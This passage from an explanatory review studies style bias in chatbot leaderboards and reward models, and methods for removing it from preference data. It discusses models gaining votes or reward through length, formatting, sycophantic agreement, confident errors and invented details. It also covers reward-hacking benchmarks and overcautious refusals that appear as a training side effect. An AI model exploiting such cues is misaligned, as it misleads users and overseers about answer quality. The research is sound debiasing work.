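A response that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Ties probably account for the remaining 13%. These are raw rates, so they also reflect which models write long responses. In the regression, longer responses, richer formatting and longer loading times were all associated with more wins, though the report does not give the coefficients. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

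Users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, which is surprising because few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but also allows that an unmeasured confounder could explain the correlation. One possible confounder is reasoning before responding, which takes time and may improve the response. In Scale AI's data, the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Part of that drop could be a penalty for useful reasoning, as in the diagram on the right.

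Adjusting for markdown is better justified in at least one case. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text when Scale AI called them through the API. A user who dislikes the plain text may be objecting to a setting that a developer could change with one line. Controlling for markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

Other style variables are harder to defend. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare responses, treats the presence of citations as a style variable. A citation can make a weak answer look authoritative, but it also lets a doctor check the claim.

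### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of its new Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena and promoted the result. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version took second place without style control and fifth place with it. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public, which came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking a few days later.

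LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose responses were longer and more heavily formatted than usual and contained many emoticons. Surge AI, which sells human feedback data and so has a commercial interest in criticising public votes, gives an example in which the model responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no direct answer. In a statement reposted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also updated its policies for model developers. According to Huang and colleagues, style control became Arena's default view the next month.

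Style control lowered the tuned version by only three places, leaving it 27 places above the released one. If the two versions were equally capable, style control missed most of the advantage that Meta gained by tuning for votes. But they may not have been, since tuning for conversation can also make responses more useful. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models had nearly the same score.

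Developers can tune for votes without knowing which cues work. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena allowed selected companies to test many variants privately and publish only the best. It counted 27 Meta models in private testing in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena. A company that picks the variant with the most votes selects for anything voters like, including cues the regression has no variable for.

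### What the variables leave out

Style control may not fully correct even for length. Between the two rounds of *RSI Arena*, the median response of the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its style-controlled score went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's assistant to 35 below. If length control worked perfectly, extra words alone would not have produced this gain. The longer responses may have contained more of what people wanted, but a single length coefficient may also understate how much voters dislike very short responses. On compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter responses, but only 6.3% among longer ones.

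Arena's list of style features leaves out some cues in the text. Zilinskas and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was in each stretch of 50 words. One standard deviation more variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text in the same regression. Variety was almost unrelated to length, so a control for length would not capture it. More variety could reflect richer language or just more technical terms.

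Confident error and sycophancy are harder to add to the regression because they depend on how a response relates to the facts. For example, two 60-word answers without markdown differ little on Arena's four style measures, even if one states a wrong date with complete confidence and the other gives the right date with a caveat. If the voter picks the wrong answer, the regression counts the win towards that model's strength. Surge AI found an Arena vote of this kind, in which the winning response invented a detail about what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. The company disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed, but this figure rests on its own judgment, and people can reasonably disagree about which of two correct answers is better.

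Agreement with the user could matter as much as length. When two responses in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' Arena sample differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 63 rating points. This rate is not adjusted for other differences between the responses, but any real effect of agreement remains in a model's score after style control. LMArena's tone labels do not solve this problem, because the model that labeled tone was instructed to ignore the user's messages.

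A general adjustment for agreement would lower the scores of models that correctly confirm what a user believes. To avoid this, someone would have to check each user's claim separately, because Arena's votes do not record whether it was true.

### Style as something users want

The unadjusted ranking suits someone choosing a chatbot to use as it is. People read the response as the model wrote it, and if headings help them find what they need, a model that adds headings is more useful to them. One can therefore argue that style belongs in the score, and that an adjusted ranking describes responses nobody received. The adjusted ranking may still help a developer who will set length and layout anyway, since style is easy to change. In AlpacaEval, a one-sentence instruction raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50% to 64%, and Dubois and colleagues argue that people look to a leaderboard to compare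 models, not prompts. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on the adjustment.

Both rankings average over people who may want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users in the dataset, each of whom had voted in at least 25 battles. They ranked the models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after every battle, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model.

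The evidence does not establish their conclusion that aggregate rankings mislead most users, because the average user submitted only 59 distinct prompts, and 20 models form 190 pairs. Rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste, and the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 on identical votes shows how much the result depends on the method. Simulating users with identical tastes would show how much noise alone lowers the correlation.

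Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For Elo ratings, the error on 18 held-out users was 35% lower than that of a prediction based on the average user. This suggests some real differences between users, but the researchers chose their prediction model's design by its error on those same 18 users, so the figure is probably too optimistic. PRISM gives more direct evidence that tastes in style differ, since about one in eleven of its participants seemed to prefer shorter responses.

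Preferences also vary with the task and the length of the conversation. On compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 34.7% higher odds of winning for summaries, while the estimate for translations was negative and not distinguishable from zero. With all the measured features in the regression, the same increase in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when users voted after a single prompt and 3.1% higher odds when they voted later in a conversation. A single coefficient for bold text therefore corrects too much in some battles and too little in others. The difference between early and later votes does not prove that longer conversations make people care less about formatting, because users decide whether to continue.

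## Building and reweighting pairs to remove style cues

Style control adjusts model scores after people have voted. A developer who trains on preference pairs can act earlier, by changing the pairs.

Suppose a dataset contains the question about boiling water on a mountain, this time with a correct label. The chosen response correctly opens with "Lower" in bold and explains air pressure in three bullet points. The rejected response is one plain, incorrect sentence: "Water boils at a higher temperature on a high mountain because the air pressure is lower." A model can fit this label by learning physics, learning to favour bullet points, or both. The table shows what each method would do with the pair.

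| Method | Change to the data | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral pair | Both responses also appear under an unrelated question, with neither as the winner | That both are equally useless there |
| Tie | The right answer appears with and without bold text and bullets, and each version wins half the time | The cue, and that the versions are equally good |
| Styled rejected response | The wrong answer gets bold text and bullets, and still loses | The cue, which answer is better, and a rewriter that adds only the cue |
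| Minimal revision | The plain wrong sentence loses to a copy in which "higher" has become "lower" | The error, and a rewriter that changes nothing else |
| Length balancing | The pair counts for less because its chosen response is longer | The cue, in a form that a program can count |
| Curation | Reviewers keep or discard the pair | How to recognise a bad pair |
| Patterning | The pair gets a weight based on its estimated effect on benchmark scores | A benchmark that sets style against correctness |

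### Neutral pairs

*RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds neutral pairs, which have a label of one half instead of a winner. One way to make a neutral pair is to put two responses under a question that neither answers. For example, the two responses about boiling water are both useless as answers to "How do I renew my passport?" A reward model that still scores the polished one higher must be responding to something other than how well the response answers the question.

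Pairing two responses taken from other prompts doesn't require a list of style cues. Such responses usually differ in length, layout and tone, so, as Moya and colleagues point out, one pair can address many cues at once. But real users never have to choose between two off-topic responses, and a reward model might learn to ignore bullets in irrelevant responses while still rewarding them in relevant ones.

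Let $m$ be the polished response's lead in reward. With a label of one half, the loss is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is the average of two ordinary losses, one for each order of the pair, and it is smallest when $m = 0$.

### How a tie moves the style weight

Moya and colleagues keep the original question and build ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in style. The ordinary DPO loss requires a winner, so they pick one at random for each tie. Over many ties, this gives the same average loss as a label of one half, without changing the training code.

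Random labels may seem unable to teach anything, but their effect depends on what the model already prefers. The model gives the polished version a probability $\sigma(m)$ of winning. When the label says that the polished version won, training raises $m$ with a force of $1-\sigma(m)$. When it says that the plain version won, training lowers $m$ with a force of $\sigma(m)$. The slope of the average loss is therefore

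$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \tfrac12\,\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = \sigma(m) - \tfrac12$$

If the model gives the polished version a 73% chance, the net push is 0.23 downwards; at 27% it is 0.23 upwards, and at 50% the two orders cancel. The versions have the same quality, so $m$ depends only on style. With a single style cue, the push therefore always moves the style weight towards zero and does not change the quality weight.

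The ordinary pairs in the dataset still reward style, so the weight settles at a compromise. Let ties make up a share $t$ of the data, and let $v$ be their mean squared style difference, on a scale where that of ordinary pairs is 1. The style weight in the two-feature version of the theory becomes

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1+\kappa-\rho^2}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{t\,v}{1-t}$$

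In this model, ties change only the denominator of the style weight, so they shrink the weight towards zero without changing its sign. For example, with $\rho = 0.4$, $\mu_c = 0.5$ and $\mu_s = 0.3$, training without ties gives a style weight of 0.12 and a quality weight of 0.45, in units of $2/\beta$. If 30% of the data are ties with ordinary style differences ($v=1$), the style weight falls to 0.08 and the quality weight rises to 0.47. If the two versions in each tie differ twice as much in style ($v=4$), the weights are 0.04 and 0.48.

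The two versions do not have to be exactly equal in quality. When they differ a little, the random labels also weaken the weight on quality, but Moya and colleagues show that this effect is small if the versions differ much more in style than in quality. If the responses in a "tie" differ in quality as much as those in an ordinary pair, the tie is an ordinary pair with a random label.

Ties do not repair wrong labels either. If a hurried labeller chose a polished wrong answer elsewhere in the dataset, that pair still trains the model to give correctness less weight. Calling two versions equal is also a decision about what the label should measure. If the bullets help people follow the explanation, the tie trains the model to ignore a real benefit.

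### Ties in a hotel recommender

In the neural-network experiment with scrambled features, replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the correlation between style and quality was reversed. Moya and colleagues then tested a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on recommending one of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on features such as its price, distance and star rating. Seven other fields, including building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on the value but almost always favoured the better hotel in the training data.

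The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the combined data. In informative ties, two hotels of nearly equal value had opposite extremes on all seven fields, and one hotel, picked at random, got the attractive extremes. In uninformative ties, the fields still followed the small remaining difference in value. The table shows how often each model chose the better hotel.

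| Training data | Fields favour the better hotel | Fields unrelated to value | Fields favour the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the fields pointed to the wrong hotel, without reducing accuracy on data like the training set. The model still relies somewhat on the seven fields, because a model that ignored them would score about the same in all three columns. This reliance is not a simple preference for the attractive fields, which would make the last column the lowest. The informative ties set all seven fields to opposite extremes, as the last test tends to do, so they may have prepared the model better for that test than for the one with unrelated fields.

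Much of the gain came from adding a small share of ties. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the hardest test rose from 64.1% without ties to about 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

The cues here are facts about hotels in the prompt, not features of how a response is written. The researchers also knew every hotel's value, so they could find near-equal pairs by subtraction. Nobody has such a number for the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, and Moya and colleagues leave open the problem of how to construct ties at scale.

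### Why an indifferent model learns nothing from a tie

Some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the slope $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$, which is zero when the model already gives the two versions equal scores. An update on one order would still move the model, but an update on the other order would move it back by the same amount, so such ties add only noise.

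A model can score two tied versions equally and still rely on style. If one version is longer and the other has more emojis, a preference for length can cancel a preference for emojis, and training on the tie then corrects neither.

The researchers measure reliance on style by the average squared contribution of style to the model's score differences. They then estimate how much each tie would reduce this reliance. The estimate depends on how strongly the tie pushes the model and on whether that push still opposes the current style weights after the other weights adjust. Some ties push in the same direction as the style weights and increase reliance on style. In simulations with a log-linear model, the estimate differed from the measured effect by about 4% overall and had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

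For a large model this estimate is expensive, so they also propose picking the ties with the largest absolute margin $|m|$, which requires only scoring each response. If the style differences follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

$$m\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a margin of 1 is then worth nearly four times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

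They tested this rule on another hotel task and on an emoji task, again with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the emoji task, the safe response was always the chosen one. It usually had more emojis than the rejected response in training but fewer in the test. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no emojis. With 500 ties selected by margin, accuracy on the reversed test was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 random ties. On the emoji task, the 500 selected ties also gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones.

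Choosing by margin could backfire when the supposed ties are unreliable. If one version in a pair is actually better, the margin will often be large because the model correctly scores that version higher. The rule would then select these mislabeled pairs, and training on them would push the model away from correct judgments. These experiments could not reveal the problem because the researchers controlled how each tie was made. *Selective Tie Learning* does not address how to construct reliable ties.

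### Giving the worse answer the better style

Another approach is to keep the better answer and make the worse one look attractive. In the boiling-water pair, the wrong claim gets a bold heading and three bullets but is still labeled as rejected, so the model can no longer predict the label by counting bullets. Park and colleagues (2024) built the *OffsetBias* dataset this way to counter style bias, and the Skywork training data now include it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* proposes the same approach.

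In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the cues automatically by training a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, for example because it restates more of the user's situation. To check an explanation, they add the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and see whether both rewards change as predicted. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, about 45% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 38% of GPT-4o's.

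Researchers identified six cues in 50 response pairs that might raise the reward without improving the answer: padding, prestigious wording, repetition of the user's context, unrequested extra topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o then added a cue to each rejected response. A filter kept only pairs in which the cue was present and the chosen response was still better.

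The printed examples show how hard it is to add a cue without changing anything else. A user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the original answer is "around 70%". The version with precise uncertainty adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question. A reward model that scores this version lower may be rightly penalising an invented number. The version with extra topics also adds content by mentioning precision and recall.

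He et al. compared fine-tuning on these pairs with fine-tuning on the same number of general preference pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both test whether a reward model resists misleading cues.

| Reward model | Test | Original | General pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
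| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted pairs did best in every row, but general pairs alone produced 60 to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. In that benchmark's own style category, targeted pairs did no better than general ones for any of the three reward models. The evidence that targeting itself helps is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where most of the improvement for the two older reward models came only with the targeted pairs. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, changed by less than two points.

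The added cue always appears in the rejected response, so too much rewritten data can make the model penalise style. In the earlier example, the style weight is 0.12. If the rewritten pairs have the same quality gaps as the others but always have a style gap of −1, the style weight reaches zero when they make up about 12% of the data. At 30% it is −0.16, and the model penalises style more strongly than it had rewarded it. A developer can avoid this by also adding pairs in which only the chosen response has the cue. If the two kinds are equally common, a combined 30% share brings the style weight to 0.08, the same as ties.

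DPO can overshoot in the same way. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result as Blank and colleagues did for two teachers: DPO adjusts a response's probability according to the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. Suppose bullets appear in 20% of chosen and 60% of rejected responses, and the two sets are otherwise alike. With $\beta=1$, a model that used bullets in half its responses would end up using them in 14%. A smaller $\beta$ would make the change larger.

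Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid naming style cues in advance. Their method, Crome, also adds synthetic counterfactual pairs, but it uses a language model to list the qualities that a good answer to the prompt should have, then rewrite responses to be better or worse on them. The developer therefore needs a language model that can identify these qualities and change them without changing the style.

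### Minimal revision

The most direct way to keep style from affecting a label is to give both responses the same style. In a minimal revision, the chosen response is a corrected copy of the rejected one. For example, if the rejected response is "Water boils at a higher temperature on a high mountain because the air pressure is lower", the chosen response changes only "higher" to "lower". The two sentences have almost the same length, layout and confidence, so only the difference in correctness can explain the label.

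If every pair were a minimal revision, training would have no style difference to learn from. Minimal revisions are much less effective at removing a style preference that other pairs teach. If they make up 30% of the data in the running example, the style weight only falls from 0.12 to 0.11. The two responses in a minimal revision don't differ in style, so unlike a tie, the pair can't directly correct a model that prefers one style.

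Most errors are harder to isolate than a single wrong word. Correcting a false premise in an argument may require changing every paragraph after it. Making a cautious answer accurate may require adding or removing a hedge, so the correction itself changes a style cue. The rewriting model may also improve the prose as it corrects the facts. Pan and colleagues mention a successful method in which a language model polishes the assistant's own responses and the polished versions serve as the chosen responses. This may produce better text, but it brings back a consistent style difference.

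A weak answer may also remain weak after it is corrected. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. This suggests applying minimal revisions to answers that are good apart from one error. But their theory assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent, and a text and its corrected copy are not. Geng and colleagues' success with pairs written by two weak models also shows that a strong model can learn from the difference between mediocre responses.

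### Balancing length and curating pairs

Developers can also leave the text alone and change how much each pair counts. Suppose the longer response won in 6,000 of 10,000 pairs. Giving each of those pairs, including the boiling-water pair, a weight of two-thirds would make longer and shorter winners count equally in total. A program can do this in seconds, but reweighting by length treats a pair won through padding the same as one won through a better explanation. If better answers tend to be longer, equalising the totals makes the model penalise length, as in the theoretical case where a style gap of zero produced a style weight of −0.24.

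Human reviewers can in principle tell those two pairs apart. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2026), Liu, Zeng and colleagues used human and machine review to discard about 35% of their candidate pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues describe such curation as standard industry practice but object that it is expensive and limited by the reviewers' intuition. It also doesn't guarantee neutrality. Fein and colleagues found that the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, among others, penalize verbose correct solutions.

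### Patterning

Wang and colleagues propose calculating each pair's weight from its effect on a benchmark. They first used 77,000 Skywork pairs to train a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of the model and recorded each version's loss on every usable training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. In the Hard split, the wrong response has the more attractive style.

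Their measure of how training pair $j$ affects benchmark split $i$ is called a susceptibility:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the altered versions. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also tend to do well on Hard, then $\chi_{ij}$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard.

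Patterning works backwards from a desired change in the benchmark losses. The weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{+} d\mu\big)_j$$

The vector $d\mu$ is the desired change, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the pseudo-inverse $\chi^{+}$ finds the smallest change in weights that should produce the desired change. The main target was $(2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, so the researchers were deliberately aiming for a higher loss on Easy. If a weight came out negative, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels. They then trained a new reward model on the weighted data.

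A second target had separate goals for each of five prompt categories, fifteen in total. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Measure | Original data | Three goals | Fifteen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
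| Training labels swapped | 0 | 5.3 | 18.1 |

With three goals, the gain of 14.2 points on Hard nearly equals the loss of 14.0 on Easy. The reward model became less dependent on style but no better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, since its accuracy did not improve on Normal, where the styles match. The effect also varied widely by category. In chat, Easy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, so style no longer favoured either side on average. In code, Easy and Hard each moved by less than half a point, leaving a gap of more than 40 points between them.

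The weights correct for more than length, since their correlation with the difference in word count is only −0.23. Wang and colleagues also tested weights based on length alone, scaled to vary as much as those from patterning. The length-only weights overcorrected, leaving accuracy on Hard above accuracy on Easy, and they reduced the RewardBench 2 score more than the patterning weights did. The benchmark measurements therefore added something useful when the weights were at the same scale.

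### A side effect on safe questions

The three-goal version sharply lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, where the right response answers the prompt and the wrong one refuses. On the Easy pairings of these prompts, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop on Easy to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs teach a reward model not to refuse without good reason, but they can also teach it that longer is better. Patterning gave them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and swapped the labels of 27% of them, which taught the new reward model to prefer the refusal in those pairs. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1, the drop on Easy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points. The overall gain on Hard stayed at 14.6 points, so the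 debiasing had not depended on lowering these pairs' weights or swapping their labels.

Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could find the cause of this fault and test their explanation. Blank and colleagues had less success tracing sycophancy to particular pairs in the OLMo 3 data, where even deleting 60,000 pairs had little effect. The fifteen-goal version avoided most of the safety problem, dropping only 1.7 points on the same pairings, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

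Patterning does not need a definition of length or formatting, but it does need a benchmark that already varies them. The study used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so RM-Bench is not a fully independent test. RewardBench 2 is only partly independent, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Other models can reuse the weights, but the gains vary. The three-goal weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The weights therefore reflect the first model as well as the data.

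### Correcting the loss or the model

Developers can also leave the pairs unchanged and correct the loss or the model, but only if they know the cue. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a length term to the DPO loss. The term accounts for part of the preference for longer responses, so the assistant does not have to learn that part. SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds features inside a reward model that respond to markdown and suppresses them during scoring. Wang and colleagues report that the largest gain on Hard in SteerRM's main tests was 10.3 points, with a loss of 5.5 on Easy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* finds individual neurons whose activity correlates with length, bold text and three other cues, and fixes each at its median value. This raised accuracy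 on Hard from 45.7% to 47.6% for the reward model GRM but lowered it from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX, while accuracy on Easy moved by about half a point in each case. The same study also tried subtracting 0.001 points of reward per character. For FsfairX, this raised Hard by 9.7 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, and lowered Easy by 6.0. Patterning with fifteen goals produced almost the same changes on RM-Bench, though it used a different reward model and far more resources.

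## Tests of whether removing one cue strengthens another

Researchers tested most of these corrections on fixed pairs of responses, and mainly for the cue they meant to remove. An assistant trained with the corrected reward may still raise its score through a different cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting one cue at a time generally carries this risk, and that the usual tests cannot detect it.

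### Two correlated cues

Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of quality, length and confident wording. The developer removes the points for length and trains the assistant again with the same $\beta$. If the three features are normally distributed among the base model's responses, the exact RLHF solution gives simple changes in the other two averages:

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\,\text{confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\,\text{quality})}{\beta}$$

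Hedges add words, so longer responses may be less confident. If the covariance of length and confidence is −0.3, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by $0.3/\beta$. If longer responses also tend to be more accurate, removing that reward lowers quality.

Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from one cue to another. In this simple model, however, the reward for confidence stays the same. Confidence rises only because this base model's shorter responses contain fewer hedges, and it would not change if length and hedging were uncorrelated. Optimization pressure does move between cues if the developer trains until the assistant reaches a fixed KL divergence from the base model. With three uncorrelated features, dropping the reward for length then raises both confidence and quality by 22%.

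Debiased pairs can also cause substitution because retraining changes the weights on all the cues. Suppose a reward model cannot detect correctness and relies on length and confidence. In the regression used earlier to analyse DPO, if chosen responses exceed rejected ones by 0.2 on each cue and the cues have a correlation of 0.4, each cue gets a weight of 0.14, in units of $2/\beta$. If the developer adds enough ties that differ only in length to bring the length weight to zero, the confidence weight rises to 0.20. With a correlation of −0.4, the same change would lower the confidence weight from 0.33 to 0.20. The developer therefore has to measure the correlation between the cues to predict the effect of a correction. Ties that vary both cues independently would shrink both weights.

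Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar problem in image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one misleading visual cue could make it rely more on another.

### A length penalty and its side effects

To test for substitution in a language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty for length:

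$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens and trained four models with each, using different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with the untrained model for comparison.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
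|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its TriviaQA answer is correct, and calibration error is the gap between that probability and the model's accuracy. The last row shows sycophancy, measured by asking the model whether it is sure.

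With the larger penalty, responses became shorter, stated confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell, while MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, scoring 0.65, down from 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty. Higher confidence accounts for only 0.04 of that 0.19 increase, and lower accuracy accounts for the rest. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

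### What the experiment leaves open

There was little length bias to remove. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers cut off training responses at 256 tokens. The smaller penalty returned responses to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy with it were not clearly distinguishable from zero. Clear harm appeared only with the larger penalty, which made responses 11% shorter than the original model's. Lamparth and colleagues treat the smaller penalty as an intermediate case that four seeds were too few to resolve. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that removing the added length does little harm but shortening responses further does a lot.

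The reward model's preference for confidence is a plausible but unproven reason that the model became more confident. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model strongly prefers direct answers to hedged ones, but Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how much the reward depended on confidence in the trained models' responses. A run with the length penalty and no reward model would help test this explanation. If accuracy and confidence still changed in the same way, the reward model's preferences could not be the cause.

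Other cues may have changed too. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested the same reward model on rewritten responses of equal length and found that it rewarded invented supporting details, which a strong LLM judge disliked. An assistant that learned to invent details would also lose accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals either, although Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reported overcautious refusals after training with a similar length penalty.

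The experiment covers one small policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts. It also penalizes length directly, which a developer using debiased pairs would not do. A direct penalty subtracts the same amount for a useful explanation as for padding. Well-made pairs could in principle train a reward model to distinguish the two, so we cannot use the drop in TriviaQA accuracy to estimate how large a side effect such pairs would have.

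### Why fixed test pairs cannot settle the question

According to the paper's main theorem, a test on a fixed set of responses, such as RewardBench or RM-Bench, cannot always distinguish successful removal of a cue from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

The proof uses one reward model that rewards quality, length and confidence, and one correction that removes the reward for length. It applies them to four base models that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. In the table, $\delta$ is a small positive number.

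| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | $+0.5/\beta$ | Successful removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $+0.5/\beta$ | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | $\delta$ | $-0.5/\beta$ | $-\delta/\beta$ | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5/\beta$ | Overcorrection |

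The reward model, the correction and the test responses are identical in all four cases, so the test scores are too. The outcomes differ because training changes which responses the assistant writes, and how it changes them depends on the base model.

In the case labelled substitution, confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another misleading cue, up or down, as redirection. This definition is broader than most readers would expect, but that does not invalidate the theorem. If the correlation with confidence is −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence rises, quality still falls and the test scores still match.

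The theorem shows that these cases can occur, but not how often. Fixed tests may still be useful in practice. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimized an assistant against each. RewardBench accuracy correlated with the assistants' performance at 0.75 under best-of-$N$ and 0.61 under PPO. A developer could therefore use such a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but not to confirm that a particular correction worked.

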